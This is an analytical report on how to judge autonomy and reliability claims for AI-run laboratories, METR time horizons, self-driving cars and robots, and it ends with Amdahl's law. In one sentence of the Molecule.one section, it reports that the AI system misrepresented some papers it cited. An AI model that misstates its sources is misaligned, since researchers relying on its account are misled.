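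Smith and colleagues write that human intervention was "primarily limited to" preparing, loading and unloading reagents and consumables. This is a fair description of an ordinary day in the laboratory, but it leaves out repairs, and preparing reagents takes more work than the description suggests. To make lysate, the staff grew bacteria in five-litre fermenters, washed and froze them, broke them open in a high-pressure machine and spun the result twice in a centrifuge. The paper's list of contributions includes eight people who prepared lysate, eight who handled supplies and did the manual experiments, and six who monitored the laboratory remotely. Some of them may have spent only an afternoon on the project, so a buyer would need to know the hours of work per plate.

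GPT-5 still did something that a simple search program could not have done. Before anyone gave it Olsen's paper, it suggested replacing an expensive ingredient, nucleoside triphosphates, with cheaper monophosphates. Jewett's group had made most of its savings the same way. Buntz reports that Jewett told Nature the final recipe was "broadly similar" to his and that it is hard to know how much his published work helped. But Jewett also told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

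The developers' published results do not compare GPT-5 with a conventional optimisation program given the same plates, reagents and lysate, so they do not measure what GPT-5 added. The developers did test whether it was useful to have a second AI model score GPT-5's designs, but they could not establish that it was. In the first three rounds, this second model played the part of a senior scientist, and the staff ran the designs it ranked highest. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring.

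### What one autonomy level leaves out

Several groups have proposed levels of autonomy for laboratories, similar to the readiness levels engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, uses three levels. A "tool" carries out well-defined tasks under direct supervision. An "analyst" works within boundaries that people set. A "scientist" forms its own hypotheses and proposes new lines of research.

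The GPT-5 laboratory fits all three descriptions. Its robots were tools, since they followed instructions that Ginkgo's staff had written. GPT-5 was an analyst when it chose mixtures from a fixed list of ingredients, and it did a little of the scientist's work when it suggested ingredients that were not on the list. The laboratory could be given a single level based on its lowest part, as Lavin and colleagues do for readiness, but then almost every laboratory would be a tool, because people still do manual tasks such as filling bottles. If the highest part set the level instead, any system that made one good suggestion would be a scientist.

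A partial solution is to grade the equipment and the software separately. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the field, lists the two in separate columns. One of its biological examples, from 2021, linked a robot in a government laboratory to a company's optimisation program. The program tuned an enzyme test after trying only 7% of the possible combinations. That is impressive software, but the figure doesn't show how much attention the robot needed.

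Even two levels leave out the skill and timing of the human work. Suppose two laboratories are both classed as analysts, but one needs a technician to refill the reagents each morning, while the other needs an experienced chemist to work out why a whole round failed. The second will be much harder to copy, because experienced chemists are scarcer than people who can refill reagents.

Developers can also make a system look more autonomous by moving the human work to an earlier stage. If engineers spend a month writing instructions for every instrument, the run may then need no intervention. This is a legitimate approach, and over hundreds of plates the preparation adds very little work per plate. But a customer who wants to run a different experiment may need another month of preparation, and an autonomy level doesn't include that work.

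### Two flawed plates out of 480

Smith and colleagues report that less than 1% of the executed designs were flawed (two plates out of 480, or 0.4%) and cite this as evidence that GPT-5 rarely invents nonsense in the laboratory. On one plate, GPT-5 tried to change a fixed volume of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up with too much liquid. On the other, its code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units, so every well received only two sugars and made no protein.

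The designs for all 480 plates had passed a software check before they reached the robots. The program checked that each design had the right layout and controls, used available reagents and kept to the permitted volumes. The developers asked GPT-5 for about twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail this check, so the share that failed could be anything from almost none to about half. Neither 0.4% nor any other figure in the paper is GPT-5's own error rate. Calculating that rate would require the number of rejected designs and the reasons for rejecting them.

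The 0.4% is still the right figure for a customer buying the whole system, because the filter is part of it and the customer would only pay for plates that got through. But someone forecasting how GPT-5 would do in a laboratory without such a filter can't use the figure. Ginkgo's engineers had to write the filter for this one kind of experiment, and they tightened it after the buffer mistake.

"Flawed" also has a narrow meaning here, covering only designs in which the staff later found a fundamental mistake. A valid design was not counted as flawed even if its mixture made hardly any protein. That is reasonable, since a search has to include bad mixtures, but it means the figure does not imply a 99.6% success rate.

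### Where the 40% saving came from

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein in it. It includes only the ingredients, not the robots, the staff or the computing. The developers reduced it both by making the mixture cheaper and by raising the yield, and the table divides the saving between these two changes. The table's yields, costs per gram and benchmark total per litre are published figures. The rest are calculated from published numbers and are not the developers' own analysis. The split assumes that the developers' reagent cost of $26 per gram refers to the cheapest mixture.

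| | Benchmark | GPT-5 laboratory | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lysate and DNA, per litre | $1,532 | $1,204 | −$328 |
| Other reagents, per litre | $144 | $79 | −$65 |
| Total, per litre | $1,676 | $1,283 | −$393 |
| Yield, grams per litre | 2.4 | 3.04 | +27% |
| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 | −40% |

The cheaper mixture and the higher yield mattered about equally. The protein would have cost about $535 per gram with the cheaper mixture alone and about $551 with the higher yield alone.

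Using less lysate and DNA accounted for about 83% of the $393 reduction in the price per litre. Lysate went from 30% of the volume to 25%, and the concentration of DNA fell by 42%. GPT-5 was probably not responsible for either change. According to the methods section, every reaction contained those amounts of lysate and DNA unless otherwise noted, and the robots dispensed both as constant volumes. Lysate, DNA and a basic buffer took up nine microlitres of each 20-microlitre well, and the model's designs specified what went into the other 11.

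The published code fits this account. In Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, the sample design contains 17 ingredients, including water but not lysate or DNA, and their volumes add up to exactly 11 microlitres. In a heading in one of its notebook entries, GPT-5 also described results with five microlitres of lysate, a quarter of a well, as "most comparable to the requested format". So the model was probably told how much lysate to use, and other amounts had probably been used at some point. This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the staff set the amounts.

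GPT-5's mixtures may still be the reason that the reduction in lysate saved money. Using less lysate normally risks making less protein, and nobody knows what the benchmark recipe would have yielded with the reduced amounts. If the yield had stayed at 2.4 grams per litre, the reduction alone would have brought the cost down to about $562 per gram. If the yield had fallen by a sixth, in line with the lysate, the cost would have been about $674, hardly any saving. If it had fallen by more than about a fifth, the protein would have become more expensive. Ginkgo could find out by running the benchmark recipe with its own lysate at the lower amounts.

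The same test would help explain the higher yield. The benchmark of 2.4 grams comes from Olsen's paper, so the two yields come from different laboratories with different batches of lysate. Ginkgo had also improved its lysate, but the cost calculation uses Olsen's lysate price. If the improved lysate costs more to make, the saving is smaller than 40%.

The later rounds are the best evidence of the model's contribution. The big changes to the plasmid, the lysate and GPT-5's tools came before the fourth round, but the fifth still brought lower costs and higher yields, and the sixth raised yields again. GPT-5's designs most likely explain those gains, although the sixth round also introduced a scoring guide written by human experts, which rewarded thorough analysis and varied designs.

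### Plates by robot, tubes by hand

Both headline costs, $698 and $422 per gram, are for reactions that people at Ginkgo set up by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in those tubes, but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates that the robots used for the search. At the same price per litre, the protein made in the plates would cost about $4,400 per gram.

The likely reason is oxygen, since a small, deep well exposes less surface to the air than a tube lying in a shaking incubator. The benchmark recipe's output also fell, from 2.4 to about 0.25 grams per litre, so the two recipes can be compared fairly as long as both figures come from the same kind of container.

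The difference matters more for judging the robots' part in the search. The developers list six top mixtures, all with nearly the same cost per litre. The one with the headline price of $422 had the lowest yield of the six in the 384-well plates, the robots' main measurement, and won only because people tested it in tubes. The plate yields of some of the others were very uneven, so their exact order means little. Still, the machine did not simply search for six months and then deliver the winner.

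A laboratory that works with plates would do better with another mixture from the list. It costs $430 per gram in tubes, almost as little as the winning mixture, and yielded 0.72 grams per litre in the 384-well plates, nearly three times the benchmark.

The developers also tried one of the six mixtures on twelve other proteins. Six of these proteins showed up on a gel, a standard test that separates proteins by size, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The mixture is therefore not a general recipe for cheap protein, and Smith and colleagues say that some proteins may need further optimisation. Running the benchmark recipe on the same twelve proteins would have made the results more informative, since some proteins are hard to make with any recipe.

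Outsiders can already use part of the result. Ginkgo Bioworks' *CFPS Economy kit* contains bacterial lysate and a reagent mix that the company developed in the collaboration, and customers add their own DNA. The recipe is therefore much closer to general use than the laboratory used to find it. Forecasters should treat the two as separate technologies, since a company can sell the recipe without selling the robots, the filter or the staff.

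### AutoDNA and the Molecule.one search

Two projects from November 2026 appear to have needed fewer people during the run. One is AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which carries out DNA experiments from a typed request. The other is Google and Molecule.one's reaction search.

| | AutoDNA | Molecule.one and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Make DNA, store data in it and detect a cancer mutation | Find a new reaction that works in one container |
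| Goal | People typed a request | People asked for a useful new reaction; accounts differ on who chose the particular one |
| Instrument instructions | AI agents wrote code from prepared descriptions of each device | Software planned the experiments and chemists adjusted them |
| Human work during the run | Restocking reagents and servicing hardware | Adjusting the plan, diagnosing the failed round and checking results by hand |
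| Reported failures | No count in the news reports | Nearly all of the first 384 experiments |
| Result | Matched known answers and expert performance | A new reaction, successful in six of seven final tests |

AutoDNA took over a job that Ginkgo's staff had done themselves. According to IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, the developers wrote a plain-language description and a standard software command for each thing an instrument can do. AI agents combine these building blocks into a program for the whole experiment, then check and correct it. Other agents search the literature, choose reagents, analyse the results and revise the plan. A scientist may therefore not need an engineer for a new DNA experiment if the building blocks cover it, but somebody has to describe any new instrument first.

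Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), which summarises the paper and a news report in Nature, lists four tests. The system matched the yields of expert-tuned methods for making DNA with enzymes. It ran several protocols at once 3.2 times faster. It wrote a short text into DNA and read it back without errors. It also detected the cancer mutation KRAS G13D, which doctors had already found.

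These are good tests of execution, because anyone can check the answers. They are weaker evidence that AutoDNA can handle a surprise, which is when the Molecule.one project needed its chemists. "Just two chores" also describes the human work when the system runs successfully. Servicing the hardware could take a few minutes a week or require a full-time engineer, and the news reports don't include the number of attempts behind the four successes. According to Freedom Bunker, the team has put the agents' outputs in a public archive, so outsiders may be able to count the failures.

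Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) posted an early version of the AutoDNA work, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, in July 2025, sixteen months before it appeared in Nature. That date is a better starting point than the announcement for estimating the pace of progress.

In the Molecule.one project, the most important and least certain entry is who chose the research problem. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, which follows TechCrunch's report, says that the researchers gave only light guidance, asking for a valuable reagent that would make a new type of reaction possible in a single container. Within three days, the AI system proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common building blocks would join. But RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, which cites Molecule.one itself, says that the researchers set the nitrogen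 task. Either achievement would be useful, but only TechCrunch's version, in which the system chose a worthwhile problem from a broad request, would be evidence that AI can choose research problems. In RBC-Ukraine's version, it found a way to do an assigned task. The exact prompts would show which account is right.

The dates also show that the project would still have taken about a month if planning had been a hundred times faster. The software planned the 384 experiments in 30 minutes. The robots started two days later, after chemists had changed the plan. When the round failed, the chemists analysed the products and found that two of the starting materials reacted badly with each other. They also ran some checks by hand before the next automated round.

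The system deserves some credit for the recovery. One of its 384 experiments happened to avoid the bad combination and worked, which showed that the idea was sound. The system then planned the next round with different ingredients. The researchers found that it had misrepresented some of the papers it cited. IT之家 reports that they think more computing power could fix some of its weaknesses, though they are not ready to hand over all the work.

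An earlier project shows how developers can report this information clearly. In June 2026, Molecule.one and OpenAI announced that they had improved the Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that drug chemists use to join a ring-shaped group to a nitrogen atom. In R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, explains who did what. Scientists wrote the prompts, corrected minor details of the procedures and approved the experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed the topic and the hypothesis, and Molecule.one's system planned and ran the reactions. People then repeated some of the reactions by hand and wrote the paper.

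The average yield in that project rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Repeating the work by hand gave higher yields for 11 of 14 pairs of ingredients. Byrski's list is short but covers most of the eight entries, and it shows that the phrase "near-autonomous" leaves out the approval and the confirmation.

### Has a system made a discovery by itself?

In the Oak Ridge roadmap, published in July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues write that they know of no verified case in which an AI agent made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment with no human involvement at any stage. They find that the leading projects fall short in different ways. The systems that reason most independently rely on people to do the experiments. The ones that make materials most independently have had their claims of novelty contested, as happened to the A-Lab. Those that complete the whole cycle alone do so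 only on computers.

None of the three laboratories here overturns that judgement. The GPT-5 laboratory improved a known process, and people set the goal and confirmed the best result. AutoDNA completed whole experiments, but its tests had known answers. This may be why Milad Abolhasani, a co-author of the roadmap, could call AutoDNA remarkable for its autonomy without contradicting the roadmap, as Freedom Bunker reports he did. The Molecule.one project comes closest, because its developers report a new reaction and robots did most of the experiments, but it was not "end to end" because it relied on the chemists' diagnosis.

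The roadmap's conclusion that no AI system has yet made a discovery alone has held up better than the reasons given for it. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues looked at several AI-generated hypotheses that laboratories had confirmed, and noted that people had chosen the problem and performed the physical experiments in every case. In the Chan–Lam project, however, a model proposed the topic and a robotic laboratory ran 10,080 reactions. The conclusion alone therefore doesn't show how many of the steps machines have taken over.

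The conclusion also depends on what counts as part of a discovery. According to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a machine called Adam formed hypotheses about yeast metabolism and tested them with laboratory robots, and its developers reported the discoveries in 2009. People later confirmed its conclusions by hand. If that manual work was an independent check on a finished discovery, rather than part of establishing it, Adam had already done by 2009 what the roadmap says no agent has done.

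Ferreira da Silva and colleagues could reply that Adam worked in a small area its builders had mapped out, or that it was not an agent in the present sense. Both replies are reasonable, but they add conditions that the original claim does not state. The word "verified" is also a problem, because outsiders have to check a discovery to verify it, and those checks shouldn't count as help. Anyone forecasting the first autonomous discovery has to decide these points in advance.

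Full autonomy may not matter to a company that wants new reactions. A system that needs a chemist for a few days each month could be well worth buying, while a fully autonomous one could still be too slow or expensive. The company would learn more if Molecule.one gave its system ten new problems, recorded who did what on each, and let another laboratory repeat the successes.

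## From a successful run to a reliable system

Even if Molecule.one's system solved ten out of ten new problems, a cautious buyer couldn't rule out a failure rate of one in four. Most demonstrations involve samples this small, so it helps to know how to calculate which failure rates a run of successes rules out.

### What a few successes can show

Call the chance of failure on any one run f. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds on the next, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean streak becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the failure rate at which the streak would happen only one time in twenty, and treat anything higher as ruled out with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

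f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 clean runs, f is about 14%. The table gives the answer for other streaks.

| Clean runs in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same result when there are more than about 20 runs. To show 99.9% reliability, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 if one run fails.

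The 14% figure is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Twenty clean runs are too few to tell a very good machine from a mediocre one. The machine may be almost perfect, so a critic who reports that it "fails 14% of the time" has made as large an error as the enthusiast.

When some runs fail, the same reasoning gives both a lower and an upper limit for the success rate p. Molecule.one's final protocol worked in six of seven trials. The lower limit is the rate at which six or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, so 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷ = 0.025 and p is about 42%. The upper limit is the rate at which six or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − p⁷ = 0.025 and p is about 99.6%. The reaction might therefore fail more than half the time or almost never.

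These formulas also assume that the runs resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand runs without a failure, all with one operator and one bottle of reagent, show that the machine works under those conditions, but not that it will work as well with other operators or other bottles.

### Fifty steps in a row

Small failure rates compound over a long job. If a protocol has 50 independent steps and each works 99% of the time, all 50 will work in about 61% of runs (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 95%. A demonstration of one step at 99% can therefore make the technology look nearly finished, even though the 50-step protocol would fail in about four of every ten runs.

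That calculation assumes that any error ruins the run. Many errors don't, because the system or a person notices and tries again. Suppose each step is 99% reliable, a sensor catches 90% of errors, and the system retries once after each error it catches. A step then fails only if the sensor misses the error (0.1% of the time) or the retry also fails (about 0.01%). Over 50 steps, the success rate rises from 61% to about 95%, about the same as cutting each step's error rate tenfold without retries.

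Something like this probably happened with AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the non-profit evaluator METR, attributes models' ability to finish longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. A forecaster who compounded an older model's error rate over a thousand steps, and concluded that long tasks were out of reach, would have missed these improvements.

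Retrying helps only if the cause of the error doesn't persist. If half of the detected errors have a lasting cause, such as a blocked pipette, those retries fail too, and the 50-step success rate drops to about 76%. Some errors, such as dropping and breaking a glass, also can't be undone. Detection is still useful in these cases because the machine can stop and call for help, and an intervention does less damage than a hidden failure.

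Failures in a laboratory often share a cause. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that instruments drift and reagents vary between lots in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, a survey of automated laboratories for materials such as gels and polymers. They argue that the system should decide whether to retry, change the protocol or avoid a whole region of experiments. Nearly all of the 384 experiments in Molecule.one's first round failed for the same reason, so as evidence of reliability they were closer to one independent trial than to 384.

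When errors share a cause, long jobs can be more likely to succeed than when errors are independent, even at the same average error rate. Suppose that on one day in ten a bad batch of reagent gives each step a 10% chance of failing, and on the other nine days nothing fails. The average failure rate per step is 1%, but about 90% of 50-step runs succeed, compared with 61% if the errors were independent. Almost every run fails on the bad day, though, and 20 clean runs on a single good day don't reveal that risk.

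### Once in ten tries, or every time

Developers can choose which runs to report. If a system succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. AI researchers call the first measure pass@k and usually write the second as pass^k. With a success rate of 20%, ten tries will produce at least one success 89% of the time, but all ten will succeed in only about one in ten million sets of ten tries.

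Reporting the best of many tries is fair when an easy, reliable check can identify the good one. A mathematician can discard nine wrong proofs, and the GPT-5 laboratory could test thousands of poor mixtures because it needed only one good recipe. The same reporting would not be fair for a self-driving car, because the car has to get every junction right.

Selecting the best of many results also tends to overstate how good it is. In the GPT-5 laboratory, wells meant to be identical typically differed by 17%, even after the staff had corrected the stock solutions. If 100 equally good mixtures were each measured in four such wells, with ordinary random error, the highest average would be about 21% above the true value by luck. The top mixtures from a search should therefore be measured again, as Ginkgo's staff did.

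Repeated tries by an AI model are rarely as independent as coin tosses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each mixed task, its overall success rate would be 50%. In six tries at each task, it would succeed at least once on 66% of the tasks and all six times on 34%. If it instead had an independent 50% chance of success on every try at every task, those figures would be 98% and 2%.

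This pattern is mostly good for users. A system that always handles the same third of the work is more useful than one that handles a random half, provided the user can learn which third it is.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR summarizes such results with one number, the time horizon, which is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed at a stated rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR runs the model on each task six times, fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

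A model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In December 2025, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the same set of tasks at about 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and about 27 minutes for an 80% success rate.

Compounding alone doesn't explain such a large gap. If the model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, about a third of its 50% horizon. The actual figure is lower, which fits the pattern in GPT-5's results. Models fail some fairly short tasks and complete some long ones, so length is only a rough guide to difficulty.

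Extending the fitted curve gives a horizon of about seven minutes at 90% success and seven seconds at 99%, but these figures are extrapolations, not measurements. METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks would distort the result.

Even the 80% figure is uncertain. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that took people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took them 30 minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon falls inside that range, so a slight change in the success rate could move the horizon by many minutes.

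METR's test suite has too few hard tasks to measure the longest time horizons precisely. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The estimates also depend on the version of the test. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models when it enlarged the suite in January and corrected a calculation error in March, so a time horizon is hard to interpret without the date of the estimate.

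Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% bar does not address reliable performance. He is right about that level, since a company that needs 99% can learn very little from a 50% horizon. But horizons at 80% have risen too. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours, roughly nine times the December figure for Opus 4.5. Even allowing for the change of suite and the flat stretch that Fithian found, that increase is hard to explain unless reliability has improved. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

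METR's tasks are also forgiving. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own acknowledgment that very few of its tasks punish mistakes, one of the differences it lists between them and real work. A model that can rerun its code until the tests pass is well placed to repair its errors. The tasks mostly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

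Work inside AI companies is less tidy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so an average is a poor guide to either job. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes for Google's.

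Those figures are far below four hours, but part of the gap comes from how task time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and they may need far longer than the specialists whose time the companies estimate. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in one of these tasks, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

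### Driverless cars, 1995 to 2026

Unlike software agents, self-driving cars usually can't retry after a failure. They also have the longest public record of any AI system that moved from demonstrations to paid use.

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan called Navlab 5. A camera and a program steered it for 98.2% of the roughly 2,850 miles. The researchers worked the accelerator and the brake throughout and steered the remaining 52 miles themselves.

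The trip showed that a computer could keep a car in its lane on ordinary American highways, in changing light and on different road surfaces. But the percentage of miles the computer steered is of little help in judging whether the driver could have slept, which depends on the distance between takeovers. If the 52 miles steered by a person had come in one-mile stretches, someone would have had to take the wheel about every 55 miles. Human drivers in the United States travel hundreds of thousands of miles between police-reported crashes.

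Twelve years later, in November 2007, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Urban Challenge for cars with nobody inside, on a closed air base in Victorville, California. The cars had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours, obey traffic rules, park, and share the road with each other and with professional drivers. Eleven teams started the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won.

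The Urban Challenge tested many more aspects of driving than the 1995 trip, including junctions, merging and right of way. The organisers still supplied a map of the course, kept pedestrians off it and could stop any vehicle by remote control. A car succeeded if it completed its mission, and each team had one final in which to show that it could. By the formula for clean runs, one success in one attempt is consistent with any failure rate up to 95%. Pooling the teams gives six successes in 11, with a range of 23% to 83%, but the 11 cars were different machines, so the pooled rate does not measure the reliability of any one of them.

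In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a small Google car with no steering wheel or pedals. The car drove on a public road in ordinary traffic, but Google's engineers had mapped the area, chosen the place and time, and kept the car to low speeds. Because no one on board could take over, the useful measure became how often the car would get into a situation it couldn't leave safely, rather than how often a safety driver intervened.

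Even a thousand successful rides can't show that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver. In 2016, the RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how much driving would be enough. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. Developers can't collect that much evidence before they launch, so they have to rely on simulation and on more frequent events, such as minor collisions and near misses.

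Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began charging for rides around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2018, at first with a safety driver in the car. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the general public in part of that area. The service showed that ordinary customers could order a driverless car for their own trips, which exceeds what level 7 of the readiness scale requires. People still did much of the work. Remote staff helped when the software could not resolve a situation, crews retrieved stuck cars, and Waymo chose which streets to serve.

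A count of completed trips isn't enough to judge reliability. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, was also carrying paying passengers without drivers in San Francisco, but thousands of uneventful rides had given little information about how its cars would behave after a collision. In October 2023, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because of what the company had told regulators, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

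Waymo has since become a large operation. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. The figures for July to September allow three different measures of reliability:

| Measure, California, third quarter of 2026 | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
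| Stops in which remote staff helped a car | 161,824 | About 4 per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles |
| Collisions, counting any contact however minor | 201 | 6.0 per million miles, or one every 166,000 miles |
| Miles with no passenger aboard | 47.9% of 33.3 million | Up from 41.1% in the previous quarter |

Waymo's cars need help every 206 miles. That interval is only a few times longer than the 1995 minivan's, but Waymo can carry the public because its cars need a different kind of help. Pomerleau and Jochem had to sit in the minivan and react at once, or it would leave the road. Waymo's cars stop and wait, and according to the company, its remote staff give guidance and leave the driving to the software. One employee can therefore look after many cars. Waymo made its cars reliable enough at detecting problems and stopping safely that the remaining failures became a running cost.

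The empty miles add to that cost. Hubbard finds that remote help rises with the distance driven rather than the number of rides, so a car without a passenger still takes up staff time. Waymo can also withdraw from conditions that cause trouble. It stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July.

At that quarter's pace, the Californian fleet would need about two years to drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Demanding that proof before predicting any paid service would have led to wrong forecasts for most of a decade, and treating the 98.2% figure from 1995 as a sign that the technology was nearly ready would have led to them for 25 years.

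### Robots on video and in factories

Robot makers now publish demonstrations much as the car developers did, but usually as video, which leaves out most of the denominator.

Remote operation is the easiest kind of human help to hide, because the operator may be in another room. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot NEO in October 2025, it disclosed that its staff could guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried one and reported that a person in a headset had controlled it for everything she saw it do. Such a demonstration is good evidence that the arms, hands and motors can do the job under capable control, but it isn't evidence that the software can provide that control. The key figure for costs is how many robots one operator can serve, because remote operation saves travel but no labour if each robot needs its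 own operator.

Editing can hide how long a robot takes and how often it fails. A clip at ten times normal speed shows a six-minute chore in 36 seconds. Cuts matter more because they can hide failures. If a chore has ten steps and the robot completes each one 80% of the time, it will complete the whole chore in about 11% of its attempts, but a crew that films each step separately can assemble a flawless video from a dozen or so short takes. An uncut clip is better evidence, but not by as much as it seems, because the crew could expect to get one after about nine attempts.

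It is harder to tell whether a demonstration was rehearsed. A robot that folds the shirt it practised on, from the same corner of the same table, may have learned little about folding shirts in general. Viewers can look for objects chosen by someone outside the company and starting positions that vary between runs.

The Toyota Research Institute did most of this properly in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which tested whether a robot learns a task better if its software has first trained on many other tasks. The researchers ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. They randomised the order of the real trials, and the people running them didn't know which version of the software was in control, so they couldn't give the version they preferred an easier start. Robots with the broader training succeeded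 more often and needed less data to learn a new task.

The study typically gave each version 50 real attempts at a task. That is a lot compared with robot videos, but 25 successes in 50 attempts still has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 64%. Fifty attempts can distinguish a good method from a poor one, which was the researchers' purpose, but they can't show that a robot is ready to work unattended.

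For unattended work, reliability is best measured in hours between interventions. The clean-run formula can be adapted to time. If a machine runs for T hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its average time between failures is at least about T/3. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that its software had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, which supports an average of at least 40 minutes between interruptions. To promise a customer an average of no more than one interruption per ten-hour shift, the company would need 30 hours without one, and a serious test could easily run that long.

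Factories can supply those hours. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its Figure 02 model had run for more than 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot moved sheet-metal parts from a rack to a welding fixture, loading more than 90,000 parts for about 30,000 cars. These are the company's own figures, but they describe a job that BMW needed done on its production line, so for that one job the robot is well past a staged demonstration.

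The totals average 72 parts an hour, or 720 in a ten-hour shift. Figure's target was to place more than 99% of the parts correctly, with no human interventions during a shift. A robot that only just met the accuracy target would misplace about seven parts per shift, so it would have to detect and correct nearly all of them itself to avoid interventions. The number of times a worker stepped in would show whether it did. If there were no interventions in 1,250 hours, the average time between them would be at least 400 hours and BMW could leave the robot alone for weeks, whereas one intervention an hour would require someone to stay nearby.

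Loading the same few parts is also a narrow job. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes reliability and long-term deployment among the problems robotics must still solve to move from narrow automation to general machines. Figure's operating hours are evidence for a forecast about robots that load welding fixtures, but much weaker evidence for one about robots that can do any factory job.

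## Judging new computing hardware from prototype figures

The main difficulty in judging a prototype processor is working out what the headline figure includes. Developers usually report the speed or energy use of one component, but a forecaster needs the figure for an entire computer completing a full task.

### From a component to a system

Suppose a job takes 100 seconds, and a new component does 80 seconds of that work a hundred times faster. Those 80 seconds shrink to 0.8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the job now takes 20.8 seconds. The whole is about 4.8 times faster. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a component speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the overall speed-up is:

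1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

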